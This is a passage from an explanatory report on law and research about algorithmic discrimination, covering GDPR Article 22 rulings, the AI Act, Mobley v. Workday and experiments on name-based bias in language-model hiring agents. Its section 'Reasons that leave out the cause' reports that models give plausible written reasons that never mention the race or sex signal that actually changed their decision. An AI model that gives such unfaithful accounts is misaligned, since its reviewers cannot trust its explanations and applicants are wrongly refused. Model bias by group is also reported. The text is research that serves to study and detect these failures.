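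The Court disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court had found that a bank refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would be unprotected, because the agency would not have to explain its calculation and the bank, which had never seen it, could not explain it either.

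Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the 2020 ruling and sent the case back to the lower court to establish how far the score determined what support a person received.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, finding no breach of the GDPR (Eurofound, 2025). According to the findings that PPC Land quotes, advisers were trained to assess a person's prospects independently, always interviewed the job seeker first, and had express authority to correct the model's result.

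VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the court annulled the ban after more than five years. By then, the AMS had had to delete all the model's data and the project was over.

The 2025 ruling is consistent with *SCHUFA* only if the advisers would have used their authority. The German bank was also free to lend to someone with a poor score, but the Court of Justice gave that freedom little weight because banks rarely used it. The Austrian model never went into regular nationwide use, so no comparable record exists for its advisers.

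The court also did not decide whether subtracting 0.14 from a woman's score is direct sex discrimination. Accuracy alone would not excuse such discrimination, and a model that complies with the GDPR can still break equality law.

### Which of an agent's steps is the decision

*SCHUFA* makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the final step. Suppose the relief agent reads 1,000 applications and passes the 300 with the highest scores to an official, who studies them carefully and chooses 200. The agent has denied the other 700 applicants a grant without anyone looking at their files. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the shortlist is an automated decision about them.

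Other steps are less likely to count. An agent that converts documents into a standard format, or tells an official that a page is missing, does not normally determine who gets a grant. But it does if it closes every file with a missing page. The order in which it processes applications can also determine who gets a grant when the money may run out, as with the American restaurant fund. For each step, a developer therefore has to ask whether a different output would have changed someone's result, and whether a person would have noticed.

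Guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An official who sees only the agent's score and summary can't tell whether the agent overlooked something in the file. Officials also need enough time to review each case. Someone who approves 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends less than 29 seconds on each.

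The share of recommendations that reviewers change is weak evidence of whether they check them. If they change 1%, they may be approving almost everything automatically, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. The city could find out which by adding 40 files in which it knows the recommendation is wrong. If reviewers correct 36 of them, the review is working, but if they correct only four, the agent is making most of the decisions, even if that is officially the reviewers' job.

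An official who gives the agent's decisions a real review can also satisfy Article 22 and still discriminate, for example by overriding the agent for members of group A but not for members of group B.

### What a refused applicant can find out

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The phone company refused a customer the contract because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, to explain the logic behind it.

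Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in terms she can understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every calculation is enough.

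A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Such an explanation is easy to produce for the Austrian model. The AMS could tell the woman in the example that her score was 64.8%, that a man with the same record would have scored 67.9%, and that the difference put her in another group. This explanation would also be her main evidence for a discrimination claim.

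A language-model agent's decisions are harder to explain. The agent can give fluent reasons for a refusal, but those may not be what produced the result, and the judgment requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied. The company could change one fact in the applicant's file and run the agent again, several times if its answers vary. This would show how much difference that fact made in this case, but not everything else that affected the score.

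### The pending rewrite of Article 22

Article 22 may soon change, though it still applied in its original form in early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar objection.

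The Commission also wanted to widen the exception for contracts. A bank could then treat full automation as necessary for a loan even if an employee could have made the same decision.

Member states rejected the first change but supported the second. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions and adds that an exception can apply even if a human could also make the decision. The Council's draft text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also keeps the existing limits on decisions based on sensitive data.

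This change would help lenders and perhaps employers, because their decisions lead to contracts. It would do little for a city that distributes grants or for the AMS, since a public body usually needs a law authorising it to automate such decisions.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament had not yet adopted one, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to adopt its position in February, after which the two sides can begin to negotiate.

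### Allocating systems under the AI Act

The GDPR applies to decisions about people, while the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which cover many systems that allocate jobs, money or places.

| What the system helps to allocate | High-risk use |
|---|---|
| Places in education | Deciding who gets access or admission |
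| Jobs | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal |
| Credit | Assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but not detecting fraud |
| Public aid | Assessing, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance |

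Motor insurance and privately rented housing are not on the list. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, but this exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The Austrian model profiled job seekers to allocate public support, so it would probably have been high-risk even though advisers made the final decision.

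Providers, the Act's term for developers, must examine the training data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override it. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

A general-purpose agent can become high-risk because of how a customer uses it. If a city sets up an ordinary office agent to assess benefit claims, the city may become the provider of a high-risk system. Under an amendment passed in July 2026, the original developer must then supply documents, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its agent into a high-risk system.

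The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

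Systems already in use on that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore start using a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it does not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Equality law and the GDPR apply regardless of these dates.

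### Sensitive data for finding bias

To check whether an agent treats ethnic groups differently, a developer often needs to know which group each person belongs to. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for identification. Exceptions include explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest.

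Equality law and Article 9 of the GDPR protect different sets of attributes. Article 9 does not list sex or age, and it lists ethnic origin, which is not the same as citizenship. Of the characteristics in the Austrian table, only health impairment is clearly sensitive data. The AMS could break down its results by sex under the ordinary rules of the GDPR, but it would need one of Article 9's exceptions to break them down by ethnicity.

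Article 4a of the AI Act supplies such an exception and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It replaces a narrower rule that covered only providers of high-risk systems. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if all six of these conditions hold:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation
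- strict controls, documented access and confidentiality duties ensure that only authorised people can reach the data
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough

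Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may now do the same under the same conditions. The bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The preamble gives the example of a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences. Article 4a does not require these deployers and providers to look for bias, whereas providers of high-risk systems will have to do so from December 2027.

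The first condition will often lead developers to test with invented cases, because changing only the name on an application doesn't require data on any real person's ethnicity. But invented cases can't show how often the agent rejects real applicants. An agent might ignore names and still reject most members of one group because of where they studied.

Many agents send their data to a model that another company runs, so including applicants' ethnicity in the prompt could breach the ban on access by other parties. It is safer to keep the ethnic data in a separate file and match it with the agent's decisions afterwards. The ban may also prevent an outside auditor from seeing the data, in which case the auditor might have to give the company a program to run on its own computers.

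The deletion rule limits what a company can learn over time. A correction that works in March may fail in September if the applicants or the model has changed. To recheck it, the company may need to collect the data again and justify doing so.

### Whether a developer may also weight by the data

Article 4a lifts the data-protection ban on processing sensitive data only for a limited purpose, and it does not permit weighting by that data. It creates no exception to the ban on direct discrimination and does not relax the limits on positive action.

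Suppose a European city lawfully uses ethnic data to test its relief agent and finds that the agent underestimates need in group B by three points on average, because it does not count debts to relatives. Once the agent counts those debts for everyone, it does not need anyone's ethnicity, so the city can delete that data.

The city could instead give every member of B three extra points. The agent would then need the ethnicity of each new applicant for as long as the rule lasted. That is hard to reconcile with Article 4a, which requires strict necessity, limits on re-use and deletion after the correction. If the agent decided alone, Article 22 would also restrict the rule, because it allows fully automated decisions to be based on sensitive data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

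The meaning of "correction" is open to some argument. Reweighting the training data uses ethnicity to build the model but not to score applicants, so it fits Article 4a better than a bonus does. But the AI Act does not settle whether reweighting counts as correcting an error or favoring a group.

Sex is not sensitive data under Article 9, so the AMS needed no special permission to include it in the model, but that did not make it lawful to let a woman's sex decide whether she got a course.

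## Mobley v. Workday and who answers for a system's decisions

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which many employers use to collect and screen applications, and that every employer turned him down. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. He was rejected for another at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

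Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has decided whether they do. The rulings so far mostly concern whom Mobley can sue and on what grounds. When deciding those questions, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

### A vendor as the employers' agent

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability bind employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any of Mobley's theories of why the laws covered Workday, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She let him amend it, and that July the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed most of the revised case to proceed (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2024).

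The three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. An agent here is a party to which an employer delegates a function that employers traditionally perform themselves, such as hiring or firing. Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent, because he described tools that rejected some candidates and moved others forward. She dismissed his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers.

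Lin relied partly on a 1982 appeals court decision about a pension administrator whose mortality tables gave men higher payments. The employer had handed responsibility for benefits to the administrator, so the administrator was liable as its agent. If Workday were right, she wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

Lin also asked the lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers using it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for it.

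Workday replied that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, had ruled out this kind of liability in 1993, when it held that workers cannot sue individual supervisors. Lin answered that the 1993 court had wanted to protect people with limited means, whom an employer already controls, from liability. Workday is a large company, and its customers do not control its algorithms.

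### Two meanings of "agent"

Lin uses "agent" to mean a person or an organisation, so the agent in this case is Workday, not the software. An AI agent, by contrast, is software that acts with little human direction. Courts look at the function the employer delegated, not at how the agent performs it, so Lin gave no weight to the fact that AI did the screening.

A system can fit one meaning of "agent" without the other. An assistant built on a language model that writes to candidates an employer has already rejected, and answers their replies, is an AI agent. Its vendor is probably not the employer's agent, because the assistant plays no part in deciding who gets the job. Lin said the same of an email provider. A vendor that rejects applicants with a fixed formula of its own design may be an agent in law, even though the formula is not an AI agent because it doesn't choose its own steps.

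Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software applying an employer's criteria "in a rote way". If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision.

Lin's ruling is harder to apply to general-purpose AI agents. An employer may write its own criteria into the prompt, but the model still determines what "a good communicator" means and which applicants qualify. Yet the company that trained the model has not agreed to screen applicants and may not know that a customer uses it for that. A firm that builds a hiring product on top of the model looks much more like Workday. The ruling does not settle whether the model's developer can be held liable. It also depends on the wording of employment statutes, so it does not automatically extend to vendors of lending or relief software.

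### Which claims have survived

Lin let the disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability proceed. A wide range of employers had all rejected Mobley, and Lin thought this made it plausible that some common component of Workday's tools disfavoured people like him.

She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination by race and age. She accepted that the tools could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race from his Morehouse degree and his age from his graduation in 1995. But he had argued only that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, and under Ninth Circuit precedent, knowing that a policy will hurt a group is not the same as intending the harm. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if he obtains evidence of intent from Workday.

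In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide claim under the federal age discrimination statute. The claim covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its tools did not recommend. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Preliminary certification lets people receive notice of the claim and choose to join. It is not a finding that the tools disfavour older applicants, and Workday can still ask the court to undo it. The certification did not include the race and disability claims.

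The age claim is vulnerable because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. There appears to have been no later ruling on the question by early December.

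On 22 June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the plaintiffs, now four people, had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that this was enough, even for applicants who live in other states. She also held that California law makes a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs need not first show that a particular employer is liable.

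The same ruling revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer. She alleges that hiring tools can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Fortune (2026) reported that 26 Meta employees made a related complaint in July 2026. They alleged that the company's AI tools chose them for layoffs using scores that people cannot build up while on medical or family leave. According to Carrier Management (2026), Meta denies wrongdoing, and a judge refused to halt the layoffs while private arbitration decides the merits.

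### Whether software can act "because of" race

Lin accepted that Workday's tools could detect race, but she looked for intent only in the company. Many lawyers think a tool cannot have intent of its own. Banks and colleagues quote Chiraag Bains, who wrote in 2024 that "inanimate machines are not capable of intent" and only do what their designers and operators instruct. On this view, if a model marks down Black applicants and nobody intended it to, there may be disparate impact but not disparate treatment.

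The rival view starts from the text of Title VII, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that "because of" calls for a but-for test, in which a court changes one fact and sees whether the result changes. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has fired him because of his sex, even if it describes its reason differently.

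A tester can run the same test on a model by changing only the applicant's race. Gorsuch also imagined an application form with a single box to tick for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer that rejected everyone who ticked it would break the law even if it took care never to learn any applicant's race.

But *Bostock* only partly supports this argument. The employers in that case acted knowingly, and Gorsuch wrote that in a disparate-treatment case the difference in treatment must be intentional. A 1999 decision by the federal appeals court in Boston, in a suit against Kodak, supports it better. The court held that a company can treat a worker differently because of race through a supervisor's unthinking stereotypes, even if nobody consciously meant to consider race. A model's unnoticed habit resembles such a stereotype, although the court was discussing human judgement.

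If a model never receives an applicant's race, a tester can only change signals of race, such as a name or a college. If the score drops when Morehouse replaces another college, the cause may be race or something else about Morehouse. If the score also drops for names common among Black Americans and for membership of Black professional associations, race becomes the most likely explanation.

### An instruction, a training choice and an unnoticed habit

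| What happened | If only people can have intent | If but-for causation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| An employer tells its agent to favour a group | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment of anyone whose result it changed |
| A developer's training choice leads the system to favour a group | Depends on the developer's purpose | Disparate treatment of anyone whose result it changed |
| The system has a habit that nobody noticed | At most disparate impact | Disparate treatment of anyone whose result it changed |
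| The employer keeps the system after a test reveals the habit | Arguably disparate treatment from then on | The same as before the test |

Suppose an employer tells its agent to favour women, and the agent adds about three points to their scores. A man with 70 points loses the last interview to a woman whose score has risen from 68 to 71. Another man, with 55 points, would have missed out anyway. Both views treat the first man's rejection as disparate treatment, unless a valid affirmative action plan covers the instruction. The second man fails the but-for test, though he could still use the 1991 rule on motivating factors. The vendor might reply that it only carried out its customer's wishes, but that reply is weaker if the agent chose the size of the increase.

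A developer that pays people to rate sample résumés and tells them to prefer younger candidates intends its system to take age into account. More often, a developer trains on a customer's past hiring decisions because they are the cheapest data available, even though it suspects those decisions were biased. Under the Ninth Circuit precedent that Lin applied, that suspicion is not enough to show intent. On the but-for view, the developer's reasons don't matter, and neither does the ignorance of an employer that bought the system in good faith.

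That result for the employer is the best argument against the but-for view. The job-relatedness defence covers only disparate impact, so an employer could be liable, with no defence, for a tendency in the system that the employer could not have discovered. EU law accepts something close to this, since direct discrimination there requires no intent. US courts seem unlikely to follow as long as they ask, as Lin did, what the company intended.

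Yet if only people can have intent, some applicants have no claim. An agent might take two points from members of group B who apply for sales jobs and give two points to those who apply for nursing jobs. Experiments have found this kind of pattern in language-model agents. The gap may vanish across all the jobs, so a plaintiff would have to know to examine sales separately. She would then rely on disparate-impact doctrine, which is itself under attack. An older applicant who sued in Chicago could not use that doctrine under the age statute.

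### What changes once someone has run the test

Suppose the employer now tests its agent and learns about the two points. This doesn't make its earlier decisions intentional discrimination, because nobody can have intended a pattern that nobody knew about. If the employer keeps using the agent for sales jobs, it will cite the rule that awareness of adverse effects is not intent. That rule is about policies that are neutral on their face, such as a test on which one group does worse. But this employer knows that its agent gives two people with the same record different scores because one of them appears to belong to B. Continuing to use the agent is closer to adopting a racial rule than to tolerating a side effect.

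Lin's hypothetical supports the same conclusion, since she treated a vendor as intentionally discriminating if it knowingly supplied a tool that excluded everyone from historically Black colleges. By contrast, a two-point difference in one small test could be noise, and an employer that repeats the test before acting is not yet choosing to discriminate. The employer can then hide names and similar signals from the agent for all applicants, which is much safer than adding two points for members of B.

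If a company is liable only once it knows that its system discriminates, it has a reason not to test for bias, or to keep the results within its legal department. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because lawyers had curated it and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday would probably lose that protection if it used the same tests to defend itself. The privilege does not cover tests that outsiders run themselves, and a company that receives their results can no longer say it did not know about any bias they show.

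## Experiments on how language-model agents treat different groups

Economists test whether a decision maker reacts to race by changing the race and keeping everything else the same, a method called a paired test. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run paired tests on language models that nobody has told to weight any group.

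Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models from eight developers. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. For each candidate, the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443. That difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in interview rates. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points.

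Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over white names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The pattern for sex was similar, as these four models illustrate.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
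| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers first overcorrected for the old bias and then brought their models closer to neutral. That fits OpenAI's models best, since recent models from several other companies still had gaps. The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study of 22 models in which nearly all favoured women, but suggests that how the task is framed and gendered language in job descriptions could change the result.

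### What realistic details change

Asking a model for a one-word answer to a short prompt is very different from how an employer would use an agent. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with similarly simple prompts and real résumés. They added one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. Gaps by race and sex nearly disappeared, as earlier studies had found.

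The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page to the prompt, as an employer might. The gaps came back even though the instructions against bias were still there. With Meta's description, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

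Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its agent with a short prompt, find no gap, and then create one by adding a paragraph about the company.

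Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that prompting did not reliably reduce the gaps between men and women. They told older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, or to explain their answers. Asking for explanations made the models hire up to 40% fewer people.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

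Karvonen and Marks also read the explanations the models wrote before deciding. In conditions with a clear gap, a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex. The researchers then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

An agent screening résumés can easily give a plausible explanation that omits the effect of an applicant's demographic group, because almost any résumé contains a respectable reason to accept or reject someone. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems a model cannot solve without working through the steps. In hiring, though, a manager who reads the agent's explanation of one rejection will probably find it sensible, and may never learn that the same résumé succeeded under another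 name. An employer that passes this explanation on to the applicant, as Colorado's new law will require in some form, could unknowingly mislead her.

Human reviewers may also explain a gap away once they see it. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, 2026) collected 506 everyday decisions in which models acting for people of different races, gender identities or politics showed significant bias. Participants who examined the disparities often treated them as reflecting real traits of the groups, and judged them plausible based on their own stereotypes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that preferred some races. The participants followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

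### An edit inside the model

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They ran a model on invented decision files that differed by race or sex and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction along which the model represents, say, race. While the model reads a real file, the edit moves its activations to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

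v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. If the white average along u is 4 and the Black average is 2, every applicant's value along u becomes 3, whether it started at 4.4 or 1.8. The rest of the activation is unchanged.

The edit cut the gaps to under one percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. It lowered the four open models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, and changed the average acceptance rate in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points.

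Legally, such an edit looks more like hiding names than adding points, because it treats every file the same way and needs no record of the applicant's race. No court appears to have considered such an edit. Making the edit requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually does not have.

### AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure what agents do to people rather than what models write about them. It covers three kinds of decision. In hiring, the model decides whether to advance a candidate and gives a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or refuses a loan and picks one of five interest-rate tiers. In medical triage, it decides whether to escalate a case and rates its urgency from 1 to 5.

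The profiles are invented and contain no demographic information apart from a name. Each comes in six versions, with names typical of white, Black or Hispanic men or women. The model receives one version at a time, so no prompt reveals that its answers will be compared. The researchers used five prompts.

| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Direct | Decide at once |
| Length control | Decide after an instruction as long as the next one, but without a request to reason |
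| Reasoning | Think step by step, then decide |
| Panel | Play an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, reach a consensus, then decide |
| Information request | State whether it wants one more piece of information, then decide without it |

The dataset contains 7,909 decisions collected in June and August 2026. Anthropic's Haiku and Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B were tested with all five prompts in all three fields. Results for two other Anthropic models, Sonnet and Fable, are complete only for the direct and panel prompts in hiring.

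A model may score the same file differently each time, so six versions of a file with different names will get different scores even if names have no effect. An early draft, later corrected, compared the spread across six versions with the difference between two readings of one file, and reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But six readings spread more widely than two by chance alone. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two readings differ by 5.6 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 12.7, which is 2.25 times as much. Chance therefore explained nearly all of the reported ratio.

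The corrected analysis also tests whether the same groups consistently come out low across many profiles. It shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce differences as large as the real ones. Four of the 34 combinations of model, field and prompt passed this test after a correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring: Sonnet with the direct and panel prompts, Fable with the panel prompt, and Llama with the direct prompt.

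White men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest group. The standard deviation of the group effect across all six groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of repeated readings of the same file. Haiku almost passed with two prompts. White men's names again scored lowest with the information request, but Black men's names scored lowest with the reasoning prompt, where the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 4.54 points, the largest in the study.

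A small difference in scores can still matter near a cut-off. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced white men in 24 of 48 decisions (50%) and Black women in 31 of 48 (64.6%), an impact ratio of 0.77. This was the only one of the 34 combinations to fall below four-fifths. Because the counts are small, the researchers treat it as a warning and not as proof of adverse impact.

The experiments found no consistent group differences in lending or triage. Haiku's lending result is weak evidence of fairness, because it approved 94% of the borderline applications and left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no gap, which makes a large effect in its lending decisions less likely. The triage results are weaker for another reason. A clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that the yes-or-no decision implied turning patients away, whereas triage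 sets priorities.

Morla and colleagues predicted that more deliberation would widen the gaps, but it did not do so consistently. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models also did not ask for extra information about some groups significantly more often than others.

Morla and colleagues describe their paper as "an instrument and a correction, not a general finding", and three of the four models they tested come from one company. Names also suggest social class, and two models that rated the names judged that most of the Hispanic ones belonged to people born abroad. The profiles are brief, and Karvonen and Marks found that prompts with little detail can conceal gaps between groups. White men did worst in every result that Morla and colleagues could distinguish from chance, which matches the direction that Karvonen and Marks found.

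### From one answer to a whole task

Despite the benchmark's name, each of its decisions is a single call to a model. The "panel" is one model playing both parts, and no tools run. The relief agent in earlier examples works in several steps, and a gap could enter at any of them. If members of B pass each of five steps at 95% of A's rate, their overall rate is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of A's. That is below the four-fifths mark, even though the ratio at each step is above it.

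Researchers have only begun to test such chains. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents that produced a bias not attributable to any single agent. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests for anti-Muslim bias with tasks that include summarising a refugee's claim for an official. A colder summary of the same facts could lead the official to refuse the claim, even though the model does not make the decision.

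### Lives in different countries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for group weights without using applicants at all. They gave models two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and made them choose A or B. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. For N lives in a given country they fitted the curve

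U(N) = a ln N + b

and then asked how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, while b is 0 for the United States and 2.3 for Japan. Ten American lives then equal one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers reported roughly that rate for GPT-4o, although the model might deny any such preference if someone asked it directly.

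The ranking depends on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested comparisons among 11 countries with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time it could, but a hierarchy of countries reappeared when that option was removed. This weakens the claim that the model has deep-seated values. It is less reassuring about an agent with 200 grants and 1,000 applicants, which has to choose unless someone tells it to break ties at random.

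The exchange rates also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no writing task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double. In a related test that ranked countries, rewording the question had much less effect than changing the task. A developer who tests an agent's consistency only with paraphrased questions could therefore miss most of the variation.

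Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, question whether one set of utilities can describe a model's preferences. They had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the estimates were consistent, the difference between the prices of two items would match the payment at which the person would swap one for the other. The models' answers departed from this too much for any single utility function to reproduce them.

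It is also unclear whether these preferences affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found coherent rankings of lives by nationality and religion in seven recent models. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high or low. Blinded judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Text written after a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of its comparisons.

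That experiment measured how much effort models put into their writing. A model could write equally well for every cause and still favour some nationalities when it distributes aid. A paired test on the aid applications would measure such favouritism more directly than any exchange rate.

### Gaps that cancel out

A model can treat individual candidates differently even when its average gap between groups is small. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of them all. It favored the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white-named one in about 1,460, so the average gap was only 3 percentage points. Some of these differences may reflect particular names rather than race, but in each case one candidate would have missed out on an interview.

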